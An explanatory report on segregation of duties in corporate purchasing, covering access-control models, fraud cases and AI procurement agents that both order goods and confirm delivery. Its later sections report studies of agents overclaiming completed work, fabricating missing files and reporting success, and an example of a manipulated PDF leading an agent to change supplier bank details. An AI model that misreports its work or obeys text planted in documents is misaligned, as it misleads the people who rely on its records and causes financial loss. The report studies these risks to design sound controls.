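Auditors often identify a weakness because they have already found an error, so the disclosures also over-represent companies with known errors. Companies that check more carefully find more fraud, too. If a business hires a separate receiving clerk and she exposes ten false deliveries, its recorded fraud rises in the same year its protection improves.

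Following companies over time gives better evidence. Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2008) studied accruals, which are accounting entries for amounts that a company has earned or owes but has not yet received or paid. Accruals were less reliable at companies with weak controls, and they improved at those whose auditors confirmed that the weaknesses were fixed. Feng, Li and colleagues (2015) found that companies with weak controls over inventory sold it more slowly and were more likely to write down its value. These companies sold their inventory faster after they fixed the controls.

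These before-and-after comparisons rule out some explanations, such as a company being in a business where inventory is hard to track. But a company that repairs its controls may also replace its finance director, buy new software and hire more staff in the same year. The studies cover many kinds of weakness together and measure the quality of accounts or the movement of stock. None isolates the effect of separating the buyer from the receiving clerk, or counts the money lost to false invoices.

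A company with many warehouses could run a better test. It could choose half of them at random, give those a receiving clerk who reports to a different department, and send outside staff to count deliveries at all of them. Without the outside count, the warehouses with better checks would report more problems because they would catch more of them.

### The manager who approved both

Separation can also fail without a bribe if the second person works for the first. Managers can override a control by using their authority to push a transaction past it. They may release a held invoice themselves or tell a subordinate to do something that looks like routine work.

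Kayricka Wortham was an operations manager at Amazon's warehouse in Smyrna, Georgia, from about August 2020 to March 2022. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Mastermind of $10 million Amazon fraud scheme sentenced to 16 years* describes how she gave subordinates the details of invented suppliers and asked them to enter these into Amazon's system. The subordinates did not know the suppliers were fake. Wortham then approved the suppliers, so that they could submit invoices, and approved the invoices too.

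She and her accomplices billed Amazon for more than $10 million, and it paid about $9.4 million. Prosecutors said the group used stolen personal information to create more than 30 fake companies, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Ex-Amazon contractor gets 16 years in prison in $10M Atlanta fraud* (2026). Fox Business' *Atlanta woman who ripped off Amazon for nearly $10M* reports over 1,000 fictitious invoices, so they would have averaged around $10,000 each, which is less conspicuous than a single bill for millions.

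On paper, one employee entered each supplier and another approved it. But the employee who entered it was following her manager's instructions and had no independent information about whether the supplier existed. She could catch a missing postcode or a mistyped account number, but she had little reason to ask whether her manager had invented the company. The only person she would normally have asked was Wortham.

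Amazon had also given Wortham two incompatible duties, approving suppliers and approving their invoices. The prosecutors' statements don't mention purchase orders or receipt records, so it is unclear whether Amazon compared the invoices with any other records. If the invoices were for services at her warehouse, Wortham might have been the obvious person to confirm the work.

A separate team checking new suppliers would have made the fraud harder, but it might not have stopped it. Wortham recruited Demetrius Hines, who worked in loss prevention, and Laquettia Blanchard, a human resources assistant. They supplied names and Social Security numbers for more fake accounts, so the fake suppliers might have passed a check that each had a real person behind it. Both later pleaded guilty. Prosecutors alleged that Hines also recruited Jamar James, an operations manager at another Amazon site, who approved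 fake suppliers and invoices even after Wortham left the company.

Wortham pleaded guilty and received a 16-year sentence in June 2023. Her partner, Brittany Hudson, owned a business that delivered packages for Amazon. In March 2026, a jury convicted Hudson on all 30 counts, including fraud, money laundering and forging a federal judge's signature, according to *Jury convicts owner of Amazon delivery business for fraud schemes* from the U.S. Attorney's Office. Hudson received a sentence of 16 years and three months.

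A manager can also defeat a check by choosing not to look. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) treat leaders' willful ignorance of dishonest subordinates as a form of joint corruption and give Volkswagen's emissions scandal as an example. In purchasing, a manager might approve every exception because her department is meeting its targets and she would rather not know how.

The person who checks a transaction should therefore report to someone other than its sponsor. If Amazon had required an employee in another department to approve Wortham's new suppliers, she would have had to persuade, deceive or bribe someone whose work she didn't assign. She might still have found an accomplice, as she did in this case. But her unknowing subordinates would no longer have counted as the second check, and she could not have approved both an invented supplier and its invoices on her own authority.

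## How software keeps duties apart

Amazon's system let Wortham approve both a supplier and its invoices. Purchasing software can block this combination, but it identifies users only by the accounts they log in with, not by who is at the keyboard. To enforce the segregation of duties, a company therefore has to express a rule about people as a rule about accounts.

Administrators keep duties apart with permissions and roles. A permission lets an account perform one operation on one kind of record, such as creating purchase orders or entering receipts. A role is the set of permissions that goes with a job. When a new receiving clerk starts, the administrator gives her account the receiving role instead of adding dozens of permissions one by one. This method is called role-based access control. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the current standard for it dates from 2012.

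Roles often follow the company's hierarchy, so senior staff inherit the permissions of their juniors. *Separation of duties for access control enforcement in workflow environments* (Botha and Eloff, 2001) gives a purchasing example in which the buyer inherits the stock controller's permissions and the accounts payable manager inherits the buyer's. Unless another rule prevents it, the manager can request goods, order them and approve the order.

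### Static and dynamic rules

A static rule prohibits any account from holding two incompatible permissions. Suppose Nina is the buyer who orders the 100 monitors. Her account has permission to create orders, so the system blocks an administrator from adding permission to enter receipts. The software checks for conflicts when her permissions are changed, so it doesn't need to track who handled which order.

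A dynamic rule lets an account hold permission both to order and to receive, but not use both on the same order. Nina and her colleague Paul each have both permissions. If Nina orders the monitors, the software logs that she placed the order and rejects any receipt she tries to enter for it, so Paul has to record the 90 that arrived. If Paul orders cables the next day, Nina can receive those.

Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, consider the static rule too rigid for real organizations, where employees often have good reasons to do both jobs. Employees can also get around it by changing roles. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri describe an employee, Bob, who places an order, loses his ordering permission and then gains permission to authorize payments. He can then authorize payment for his own order without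 ever having held both permissions at once. Similarly, Nina could order monitors on Monday, transfer to the receiving dock on Wednesday and record their arrival on Friday. The company can prevent this by settling her open orders before she moves, or by tracking who placed them.

Some software uses "dynamic" for a weaker rule, which stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same login session. Nina could still order the monitors as a buyer, log out, and log back in as a receiver. Li and colleagues argue that this rule isn't suitable for separating duties. Its purpose is to limit users to the permissions they need for their current task, which reduces the damage from a mistake or a stolen session.

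| What Nina tries to do | Static rule | One-session rule | Per-order dynamic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order monitors and receive them in one session | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Order monitors, log in again and receive them | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Receive cables that Paul ordered | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Change jobs, then receive monitors she ordered earlier | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

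A per-order rule that bars everyone from taking a second step on an order can also be stricter than necessary. Simon and Zurko propose checking each user's history instead, so that one person may perform several steps on an order but never all of them. The software would record which user performed which action on which item. It could also enforce the sequence of steps, for example by refusing an approval until someone has filled in the order properly.

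Forbidding pairs of permissions may still let fewer people control a purchase than a company wants. Suppose the company wants at least three people to handle ordering, receiving, matching and paying. It forbids anyone to both order and receive, or to both match and pay. Nina can still order and match while Paul receives and pays, so two people control the whole purchase without breaking either rule. If the company instead forbids every pairing of ordering, receiving and paying, those duties require three different people.

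With four duties, a manager can check on paper whether a set of role rules achieves the intended separation. For large systems, Li and colleagues proved that this check is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Programs designed for such logic problems often work well in practice. The company has to repeat the check when it changes a role, because adding one permission to the buyer role can defeat a rule that used to work.

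### The Clark-Wilson model

In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed a model for protecting business records. Much of computer security at the time followed the needs of the military, which wanted to stop people from reading secrets. Companies have secrets too, but they also need accurate accounts, and limiting who can read a record doesn't make it accurate. For example, a receiving clerk could change a count of 90 monitors to 100 without reading anything she isn't allowed to see.

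Clark and Wilson therefore modeled their proposal on bookkeeping. Accountants had long divided duties and used double entry, in which they record each transaction in at least two accounts so that a one-sided change leaves the books out of balance. Computer security groups held a three-day workshop in response to the proposal that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

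Under the model, users can change protected data only through approved procedures. Someone must first certify that a procedure turns valid records into other valid records. The system then keeps a list of permitted combinations of user, procedure and data. For the monitor purchase, the list might look like this:

| User | Procedure | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Create an order | Purchase orders |
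| Receiving clerk | Enter a delivery | Receipt records |
| Accounts payable clerk | Run the match | Orders, receipt records and invoices |
| Finance manager | Release a payment | Approved invoices and the payment account |

The receiving clerk can use the delivery screen, but she can't open the underlying database and overwrite a number. Each procedure logs enough information to reconstruct what happened. Data from outside, such as a supplier's invoice, is untrusted until a procedure accepts it. Separate procedures test whether the records are valid as a whole, for example by checking the clearing account against the receipts and invoices. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it, since she could otherwise approve a faulty one and exploit it.

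Certified procedures keep the records consistent with one another. If the clerk enters 100 monitors when 90 arrived, the procedures will correctly carry the 100 into the stock account, the clearing account and the match. Clark and Wilson, as quoted by Li and colleagues, explained that "computers cannot verify external consistency directly", because they normally have no sensors to observe the real world. The model therefore relies on different people performing different parts of a transaction. To make collusion riskier, Clark and Wilson also suggested choosing those people at random, so that a dishonest buyer couldn't know in advance who would receive the goods.

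According to Simon and Zurko, the model left a security administrator to maintain the separation by hand. Because this was difficult, administrators rarely redid it, and the permitted combinations stayed fixed. The model also didn't include the certifier's identity, so the administrator had to remember who had certified each procedure and keep that person from running it.

### When nobody can finish the order

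Workflow software automatically passes a purchase from one task to the next and controls which employees may perform each task. In Botha and Eloff's example, a stock controller prepares a requisition, a buyer completes the order and an accountant checks that there is enough money. Orders above 10,000 then go to the accounts payable manager for approval.

Botha and Eloff built a prototype that applies separation rules when it prepares each employee's list of tasks. In their demonstration, Tom, Dick and Harry are all managers who can complete and approve orders, and Tom and Dick are brothers. After Tom completes an order, the approval task appears only on Harry's list, because Tom can't approve his own order and the administrator has set the software to treat the brothers as one user.

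The software checks the rules again when Harry opens the task, because his permissions may have changed. His permission to approve lasts only while he works on that task. This also solves the problem of inherited permissions, since a manager who fills in for a buyer receives only the buyer's permissions for that order. The prototype shows that such rules can work together, but Botha and Eloff noted that building the task lists was slow and would need more work for large systems.

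Strict rules can leave a purchase stuck. Crampton (2005), in *A Reference Monitor for Workflow Systems with Constrained Task Execution*, gives the example of two tasks that different people must perform, where only one employee is authorized to do the second. If she does the first task, nobody can do the second. The software should therefore block her from the first task, even though she has permission to do it and hasn't broken any rule.

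The same thing can happen in an office of three. Suppose different people must order, receive and pay, and the staff have these permissions:

| Employee | Order | Receive | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paul | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rosa | Yes | No | No |

Nina, Paul and Rosa all have permission to order the monitors, but if Nina orders them, nobody else can receive them, and if Paul orders them, nobody else can pay for them. Only Rosa can place an order that the office can finish, so buying stops when she goes on vacation.

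Crampton proposes that before software lets someone perform a task, it should check that she is authorized, that she would not break a separation rule, and that the remaining staff could still finish the process. Software that makes only the first two checks enforces the rules but can leave monitors in the hallway with no one allowed to record their delivery. Someone will probably ask an administrator for an extra permission or borrow a colleague's password. The company can prepare for vacations more safely by training a second person to receive goods.

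Workflow software can also require one person to perform two tasks. In Crampton's purchasing example, the employee who creates an order must also sign for the goods but can't create the payment. A different employee must countersign for the goods. This is an independent check only if the second employee counts them. Otherwise the buyer has confirmed her own delivery, and the software can't detect that.

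### Scanning for conflicts

Companies also need to find conflicts that already exist in their purchasing systems. Employees change jobs, cover for absent colleagues and keep permissions they no longer need. A conflict check usually works as follows:

1. The company writes a rule set of forbidden pairs, such as ordering and receiving, or editing the supplier master file and paying suppliers.
2. An administrator lists every permission that allows someone to perform each duty.
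3. The software adds up the permissions that each account gets from all its roles.
4. It lists every account that can perform both duties in a forbidden pair.
5. A manager removes one of the permissions, or explains why the employee needs both and adds a compensating control.

Translating duties into permissions takes the most care. If four permissions let someone create or change an order and three let someone enter or correct a receipt, keeping ordering and receiving apart means forbidding 12 pairs of permissions. An administrator who forgets the permission to correct receipts leaves out four of them. A buyer with that permission could then order 100 monitors, wait for the clerk to record 90 as received, and change the number to 100 without being flagged for conflicting permissions. Botha and Eloff thought listing individual permissions could be too laborious to be practical. A rule about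 whole roles is easier to write, but it won't detect the conflict if someone adds a receiving permission to the buyer role.

Software can check for conflicting duties before an administrator grants a new role or periodically across all accounts. Botha and Eloff's administration tool ran the check in advance and suggested how to fix a forbidden assignment. Periodic scans are useful because they catch old conflicts and changes that bypassed the advance check.

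Many of the conflicts on the list may be false alarms. For example, an employee might have permission to order for the Denver office and receive for the Boston office, but not both for the same office. A scan that ignores locations will flag her. It will also flag Nina and Paul, who can each order and receive, even if a dynamic rule already stops them from receiving their own orders. A manager with hundreds of such entries to review may start justifying them by habit, as supervisors do with held invoices.

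A scan of permissions may flag 40 employees who can both create and receive purchase orders. The company can then search past orders for any that the same account created and received. If three of the 40 received their own orders, a manager can look at those three first. The other 37 could still do the same, so their permissions need attention too.

A scan of one system can also miss conflicts that span two. Nina might order monitors in the purchasing system and enter receipts in a separate warehouse system. Neither system gives her both permissions, so neither scan flags a conflict. To find it, the company has to combine the lists of permissions and work out that "npatel" in one system and "W1047" in the other are the same person. Employee numbers can connect the accounts, but a contractor may not have one.

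### One person, several accounts

Segregation of duties requires two people who act independently, but even a perfect scan shows only that two accounts are separate. Simon and Zurko addressed part of this problem when they wrote that companies must separate duties "between users, not just principals" (a principal is the identity a user logs in with). They suggested grouping all of one person's accounts and applying the rules to the group.

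Keeping duties apart in software depends on the company knowing which accounts each employee has. An employee might keep an old account after changing jobs, or have a second one from earlier work as a contractor. If Nina orders monitors with one account and receives them with the other, the software records two different people. A dynamic rule, which blocks an account from performing two conflicting steps in the same purchase, doesn't stop her because each account has performed only one.

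Shared passwords have the same effect without any extra accounts. A busy receiving clerk might give Nina her password so Nina can clear a late delivery. The log will show that the clerk entered the receipt, and an auditor will have no reason to doubt it. Requiring a code from the clerk's phone at each login makes sharing an account harder, though she can still read the code to a colleague she trusts.

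Administrators can get around the rules because they maintain them. An administrator could give herself permission to enter receipts at 9:00, record 100 monitors at 9:05 and remove the permission at 9:10. A scan of permissions at the end of the month would find nothing. She could also create an account for a clerk who doesn't exist, or change the database directly. The company can have the system send a record of every permission change to someone outside her department, in a form she can't edit. That person has to check whether each new account belongs to a real employee.

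Two real people with their own passwords may not be independent of each other. Botha and Eloff's software can stop Dick from approving his brother Tom's orders, but only after an administrator has recorded that they are related. At McKesson & Robbins, Musica's brothers worked under assumed names, so nobody would have known to record the relationship. Wortham's subordinates at Amazon also had their own accounts, but they took instructions from her.

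### Bots with accounts of their own

Programs also log in to purchasing systems. Many companies use bots to copy data between screens, compare records and fill in forms, which is called robotic process automation. Deloitte's *Refocus your robotic process automation lens* describes these bots as rule-based software that replicates human actions and can't learn from patterns in data or make judgments.

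A bot may use a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. If one bot takes over work from several clerks, its account can end up with all the permissions that were divided among them. For example, a bot might create routine orders, copy quantities from suppliers' dispatch notices into receipt records and run the three-way match. A scan for incompatible duties would flag that account.

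The company could split the work between two bots with separate accounts. The next scan would find no conflicts, but one employee may have written both programs. She could add a line to the receiving bot that makes it record whatever quantity a certain supplier bills. The ordering bot would create the order as usual, and the match would pass. She would control both ordering and receiving without logging in to the purchasing system.

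With a bot that follows fixed rules, it therefore matters most who can change them. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024), guidance commissioned by COSO, recommends that the people who develop and test changes to a bot should not be able to put them into live use, much as GAO suggests for other software. Companies should also restrict access to the bot's code by job role and require a formal request, testing and approval for each change. A second person then has a chance to find the line about the favored supplier before the bot runs it. This kind of review works less well for an AI agent that chooses some of its own steps.

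Under the guidance, companies should also keep an inventory of bots that run unattended, listing each one's purpose, location, version and assigned responsibilities. This is hard because employees outside the IT department can build bots themselves, and the company may not know about all of them. For bots already running, Eulerich and colleagues recommend logs detailed enough for an auditor to retrace and reproduce what each bot did, and alerts when a bot departs from its schedule. For example, if the receiving bot normally runs at noon but records a delivery of 100 monitors at 3 a.m., someone should find out why.

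Eulerich and colleagues base their advice on earlier research that drew on interviews with auditors, IT specialists and others who work with bots. The interviews are useful evidence of the problems companies have, such as bots multiplying without oversight, but they don't measure how much fraud or error the recommended controls prevent.

The guidance is that companies should check that a bot doesn't weaken or bypass important controls, but it doesn't list which purchasing duties one bot may combine. Each company has to decide that itself. Reviewing the code isn't enough, because two people can approve a bot that works as its developer intended, even if it was designed to post receipts automatically for goods nobody has counted.

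## When one AI agent orders the goods and confirms their delivery

Software companies now sell AI agents for nearly every step of a purchase, including recording the receipt of goods. Most do one job each, and some only prepare a decision for an employee to make. But a company can connect several agents, or buy one that handles both the order and the receipt. The agent that placed the order then also produces the record meant for checking it.

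### What purchasing agents can do

An employee can now start a purchase by asking for goods in plain language. In an example from Oracle's *AI Agent* help pages, someone types that she wants two widescreen monitors. The agent shows her the three best matches and can create and submit the requisition.

Agents have less freedom over the order itself. Coupa, which makes purchasing software, has an agent that turns a request into a sourcing event, an invitation for suppliers to bid. According to *The Agentic Enterprise Is Here* (Lombardo, 2026), the agent either publishes the event or sends it to the purchasing team with an explanation. Lombardo, Coupa's product chief, promises "a human always in the loop" but doesn't say what that person does when the agent publishes the event itself.

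Microsoft's *Procurement Agent overview* describes a preview product that reads suppliers' emails about existing orders. The agent identifies the changes a supplier wants and estimates their effect on stock and production. An employee sees the original email alongside the proposed change and then decides. According to Microsoft, the agent automates half of the email about purchase orders at Farmlands, a farmer-owned supplier in New Zealand, and should save about 20 hours of work a week.

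Oracle's agents need the least human involvement at the receiving stage. In one version, an employee pastes a delivery email into a chat box and the agent creates the receipt. A later version monitors a mailbox and creates a receipt from each carrier's delivery confirmation. Oracle says this version doesn't need anyone's approval by default, although a company can add a step in which someone approves the receipt by email. Oracle intends the agent for goods that don't need strict oversight, such as promotional items sent straight to a conference venue, but mentions no limit on their price.

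SAP (2026) describes a similar tool, the Receiving Assistant, which can create goods receipts automatically. SAP planned to release it in September 2026 with assistants for requisitions and buying. The product page, SAP's *Receiving Assistant*, lists an agent that "generates goods receipts or guides users through their creation". The difference matters to a company that wants an independent count, because only the second option involves a person who might have seen the goods.

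Agents also process invoices and payments. The agent described in Oracle's *Payables Agent for Invoice Ingestion, Compliance, and Control* handles an invoice from capture until it is ready for payment. Employees review the exceptions and can cancel the invoice, correct it, or release it if they think the software flagged it by mistake. Coupa (2026) reports that in its first five weeks, its payment agent ran 14 batches containing 2,395 payments totaling $20.1 million, an average of about $8,400 per payment. These figures don't measure how many of the payments were correct.

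| Step | Agent's work | Status in 2026 | Employee's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requisition | Oracle: finds the item and submits the request | Documented for customers | Asks for the item |
| Sourcing | Coupa: invites suppliers to bid | Part of the September release | Oversight and approval |
| Order changes | Microsoft: reads suppliers' requests | Preview | Decides on the change |
| Receipt | Oracle: creates it from a carrier's email | Documented for customers | None by default |
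| Receipt | SAP: creates it automatically | Announced for September | May complete it with guidance |
| Invoice | Oracle: prepares it for payment | Released | Handles exceptions |
| Payment | Coupa: runs payment batches | In use | Not stated |

Some products combine these steps. Riff, a smaller software company, advertises one agent that turns requisitions into orders, chases late deliveries, matches packing slips to order lines and keeps the receipt records up to date. According to Riff's *Supplier Communications Agent*, the agent refers exceptions to the buyer when it can't resolve them. This seller's description doesn't show how many customers let the agent do all of this unsupervised, but a human buyer with the same tasks would fail any check for incompatible duties.

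*Emergence of multiagentic AI in S&P*, by the consulting firm Deloitte, proposes eight groups of agents, including one for purchasing and another for invoicing and payments, under a single coordinating agent. It recommends limiting the agents' access and defining when they must turn to a person, but does not discuss whether the same coordinator should direct both the order and the payment.

A company can also create such an agent by accident. Coupa lets agents from other makers read and change its purchasing data with the permissions of the employee they work for. If Nina is allowed to both order and receive goods, her agent is too. A rule that stops her from receiving her own orders would also stop the agent, as long as it works through her account.

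### The monitor purchase with an agent

Suppose one agent acts as both buyer and receiving clerk. It orders 100 monitors at $200 each. The supplier's warehouse packs only 90 by mistake, but its system sends a dispatch notice for 100. The agent reads the notice and records 100 monitors as received. The supplier then bills for 100 at $204 each.

The invoice passes all three tests. The supplier billed for 100 monitors, which is both the number ordered and the number recorded as received, and the price of $204 each is within the 3% tolerance. The company pays $20,400, although it received only 90 monitors and owes $18,000 for them at the agreed price. The receipt test stopped this payment when a clerk counted the delivery.

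The clearing account doesn't reveal the mistake later, either, because the agent recorded as many monitors as the supplier billed for. The stock records show 100 monitors. The company may not notice the mistake until an employee is left without a monitor, and by then it has already paid the supplier.

If the agent copies the quantity from the order, the three-way match becomes a two-way match, just as it does when software posts receipts by date. Using the dispatch notice is slightly better, since a notice for 90 would still have stopped a bill for 100, but the company is then comparing its own order with two documents that the supplier wrote.

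The check can be weaker than a two-way match if the agent is also allowed to change orders. Suppose the supplier emails to say that the price is now $210, and the agent updates the order. The supplier sends a dispatch notice for 100 monitors and a bill for 100 at $210, and the company pays $21,000. Every figure in the match except the quantity ordered came from the supplier. Microsoft avoids this by leaving the decision on a price change to an employee. Oracle, however, has an agent that writes the dispatch notice from an email, so a company that also creates receipts from such notices could end up with both records based on one message.

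Several other checks still work:

- A manager approves the requisition, so the agent can't decide alone that the office needs 100 monitors.
- The order limits the price and the quantity, provided that the agent can't change it after approval.
- The match adds up earlier bills, so it still catches most simple duplicates.
- If someone else maintains the supplier master file, the agent can't pay a supplier that it has just invented.
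- An employee may still authorize the payment, though all she sees is three documents that agree.

None of these checks depends on how many monitors arrived. A stock count does, but it may come months later.

### Four ways for an agent to confirm delivery

An agent can't see what arrives at the loading dock, so it has to get the quantity received from another source. It can trust the supplier's message, pass on a scan from the dock, ask the employee who wanted the goods, or read the carrier's record. A company can judge each source by asking whether the number would have been different if ten monitors had been missing, and whether the agent could have changed it.

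| Source | If ten monitors are missing from sealed crates | What the agent could change |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's dispatch notice | Still shows 100, unless the supplier noticed | The number it copies |
| Dock scan | Shows 90 if a clerk scans every monitor | Nothing, if the scanner creates the receipt directly |
| Requester's answer | Shows 90 if she counts them | The wording of the question and the number it enters |
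| Carrier's record | Still shows that all the crates arrived | The number it copies, though accounts payable can look up the original |

The dispatch notice is the weakest source for confirming delivery. The supplier normally sends it before the goods arrive, so it can't reflect what happens in transit or at the dock.

A dock scan is the strongest evidence of delivery, but its value depends on what the clerk scans. If she opens the crates and scans each monitor's serial number, the system receives 90 serial numbers. If she scans one label on the pallet, it receives whatever quantity the supplier stored in the label, so the scan is little better than a dispatch notice with a time and place attached. If the agent writes the receipt from the scan, the company should keep the original scan where the agent can't alter it.

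The reliability of the requester's confirmation depends largely on how the question is worded. "Can you confirm that your 100 monitors arrived?" includes the expected answer, so a busy office manager will probably just say yes. Asking "How many monitors do you have?" makes her count them, as in a blind count. She should also enter the number in the receipt herself, because if she tells the agent in a chat and the agent fills in the receipt, accounts payable is relying on the agent's report of what she said.

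The value of Oracle's optional approval step depends on who gets the email. An employee at the venue can look at the boxes before approving the receipt, but one at head office can only check that the agent copied the carrier's message correctly.

Like other carriers' records, that message is better evidence of when and where the goods arrived than of how many there were. Relying on it is a sensible compromise for a $300 box of pens at a conference, since sending someone to count the pens would cost more than the likely loss, but it would be a poor way to confirm $20,000 worth of monitors. The company also has to make sure the email came from the carrier. It can have the agent look up the tracking number with the carrier directly, and have accounts payable repeat the search for expensive orders.

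### Does the old rule apply to an agent?

There is a reasonable case for letting one agent both order goods and confirm their delivery. An agent has no use for stolen goods and no bank account, so nobody can tempt it with a share of the money. It can also log every step, which few receiving clerks do. Lombardo emphasizes this kind of record and promises a complete audit trail and actions that stay within existing permissions. If companies separate duties to stop people from stealing and hiding the theft, they might not need to do so for software that does neither.

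In *When Your AI Procurement Agent Goes Rogue*, Nanda, who has advised companies on purchasing systems, argues that an agent that creates purchase orders should not confirm receipts or approve invoices. He says he has seen human buyers confirm their own deliveries and continue after auditors objected. He thinks an agent doing the same would be harder to spot because it works through a service account that the company's conflict reports may leave out.

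He describes the result as one entity controlling all three records in the match. This is a little overstated, since the supplier still writes the invoice. His point about conflict reports also depends on whether the company's scan includes service accounts. If it does, it would flag an account that can both order and receive.

In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), two consultants at PwC, describe a technology company with separate agents for sales, accounting, payroll and purchasing. No single agent had conflicting permissions. When a deal closed, the agents recorded the revenue, bought outside services to fulfill the contract and raised the salesperson's commission, each in its own system. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 deals on which the company had paid more in commission than it earned.

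Acciarri and Sullivan conclude that companies should assess segregation of duties across the whole chain of agents' actions. They don't name the company in their example, so outsiders can't check the story, and PwC advises clients on this problem. The example also concerns a missing review of profits more than incompatible duties. But the reasoning also applies to the monitors. A company could use separate agents, with separate accounts, to order and receive goods, and let the receiving agent read the supplier's dispatch notice. A scan would find no conflict, but the company would still pay $20,400.

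The argument that an agent has no reason to steal can be tested against four ways in which a purchase goes wrong.

Suppose the agent misreads the requisition and orders 24-inch monitors instead of 27-inch ones. The supplier's notice lists 24-inch monitors, which matches the order, so the agent records them as received. A clerk checking the requisition, or the employee who wanted the monitors, could have noticed the mistake. The agent's log is accurate at every step but contains no warning, because nothing the agent read after placing the order contradicted it.

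A dishonest supplier doesn't need the agent's cooperation if it learns which message makes the agent create a receipt, much as the Pentagon's suppliers learned how far they could raise prices without a review. Nanda adds that a supplier could plant misleading text in the documents an agent reads. In his example, a manipulated PDF leads the agent to change the bank details in the supplier master file.

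A dishonest buyer normally has to persuade the receiving clerk to help, and the clerk may refuse or report her. If an agent does the clerk's job, the buyer may only need to give it an instruction, such as to treat emails from a certain address as proof of delivery. If each thief has a 5% chance of losing $40,000, as in the earlier example, a buyer and a clerk must steal more than $4,000 for both to gain on average, but a buyer with an agent that follows her instructions gains from any theft above $2,000.

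The log could restore the difference. If it raises the chance of catching her from 5% to 10%, her expected loss rises to $4,000. But someone has to read and understand the log, and an instruction about an email address looks like ordinary setup work.

A company might judge its agent by the share of orders it closes within 30 days. If the agent orders 100 monitors, recording 90 as received leaves the order open and means more emails to the supplier, while recording 100 closes it. If the agent's training or instructions favor closed orders, it may come to record full deliveries on weak evidence. The agent would gain no money from a false receipt, but the company would lose as much as if a thief had written it.

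So the argument holds for theft by the agent for its own benefit, but the rule was never meant to prevent only that. A log alone can't fill the gap, because it records what the agent read and did, which doesn't show that the monitors are missing.

### How accurately agents report their own work

An agent that records a delivery is reporting that a task is complete. Researchers have begun measuring, mostly in software work, how often such reports are false.

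*MCAIR* (2026) bases its definition on two yes-or-no questions about each task: whether the record of the agent's actions supports the conclusion that it completed the task, and whether the agent's final report claims that it did.

| | Report claims completion | Report does not claim completion |
|---|---|---|
| Actions support completion | Faithful | Understated |
| Actions do not support completion | Unfaithful | Faithful |

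An agent is unfaithful in this sense if it records 100 monitors without checking any source, then reports that it has confirmed the delivery. But the company would still overpay if the agent read the supplier's false notice and faithfully reported having done so. More honest agents would therefore solve only part of the problem.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the study with the closest parallel to a delivery check, gave agents sets of files to review. The agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. For each model, between 59% and 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap, much as a warehouse clerk might open eight of ten crates and sign for all ten. At least about 40% of all runs were therefore both incomplete and misleading. Runs with overclaims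 were also more likely to miss defects that the researchers had planted.

Agents also claim to have changed things that they have only looked at. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the system on two sets of test tasks. One set, AppWorld, uses personal apps whose databases the researchers could check without relying on anything the agent wrote. Among the types of agent that explicitly announce when they have finished, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success.

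False claims of completion were more common on easier tasks, because agents hardly explored before making them. Receipt records may be prone to the same problem, since they take only a few fields to fill in. The study also found that AI models used as judges often accepted the false claims. Confident wording misled the judges in one set of tasks, and long, complicated sequences of actions misled them in AppWorld.

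Some agents go further and invent the missing evidence. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents in environments with parts deliberately broken, for example by making a file unavailable. Instead of reporting the failed download, an agent might make up the file's contents, save them under the expected name and report success. All 11 agents showed this kind of deception. They included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, so the result may not describe the agents that companies buy now. But a purchasing agent that can't find a delivery confirmation is in much the same position as an agent that can't download a file.

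*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified false claims in agents' reports and found that 235 of them (69.3%) overstated how far the agent had succeeded. In 56 claims, the agent had completed one step or passed a limited check and inferred a result that it hadn't tested. One agent reported that a program should start normally, although its test had never used the program's real services. A purchasing agent would make the same mistake if it treated a dispatch notice as proof of delivery. These figures cover only claims already found to be false, so they don't show how often coding agents' reports are wrong.

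In most of these studies, researchers could see what the agent had done by opening a file or querying a database. But if a purchasing agent wrongly records that 100 monitors arrived, every database in the company will show the same number, and the error can be found only by checking for the monitors in the building.

### Tests of bookkeeping

Accounting is closer to purchasing than coding is, and tests of AI models on accounting tasks have produced mixed results. In 2025, Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, created AccountingBench to test whether popular models could close the books of a real business, using one year of its financial data. Closing the books means reconciling a period's records and correcting them until the accounts are final.

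A full-year test is demanding because each month starts from the previous month's balances. If a model records ten monitors too many in March and nobody corrects it, the stock figure is still wrong in December. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* counts the result as a failure and as evidence that such models aren't suited to accurate accounting work. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the test is a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

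DualEntry, an accounting software company, tested 19 general-purpose models on 101 accounting workflows, including accounts payable and bank reconciliation. The best model was 77.3% accurate, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. But Digits, another software company, suggests that the leading models now categorize transactions about as accurately as people do.

These findings are compatible, since deciding whether a bill belongs under office equipment is easier than reconciling a bank account. Both companies also sell accounting systems, so they have a commercial interest in their conclusions. DualEntry concludes that models need the controls of an accounting system around them, and Digits concludes that the system matters more than the model.

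A model with perfect scores on these tests could still record the wrong number of monitors. The tests check how the model uses the documents it is given, but they don't check whether a document that lists 100 monitors is accurate.

It is unknown whether agents record more false deliveries than receiving clerks, who also miscount and sometimes sign without looking. Nobody appears to have published a trial that compares the two on the same real deliveries, with outsiders counting the goods. Software vendors' figures don't answer the question either. Coupa, for example, reports that many customers have cut the time from request to order by up to half, but gives no rate of wrong receipts or wrong payments.

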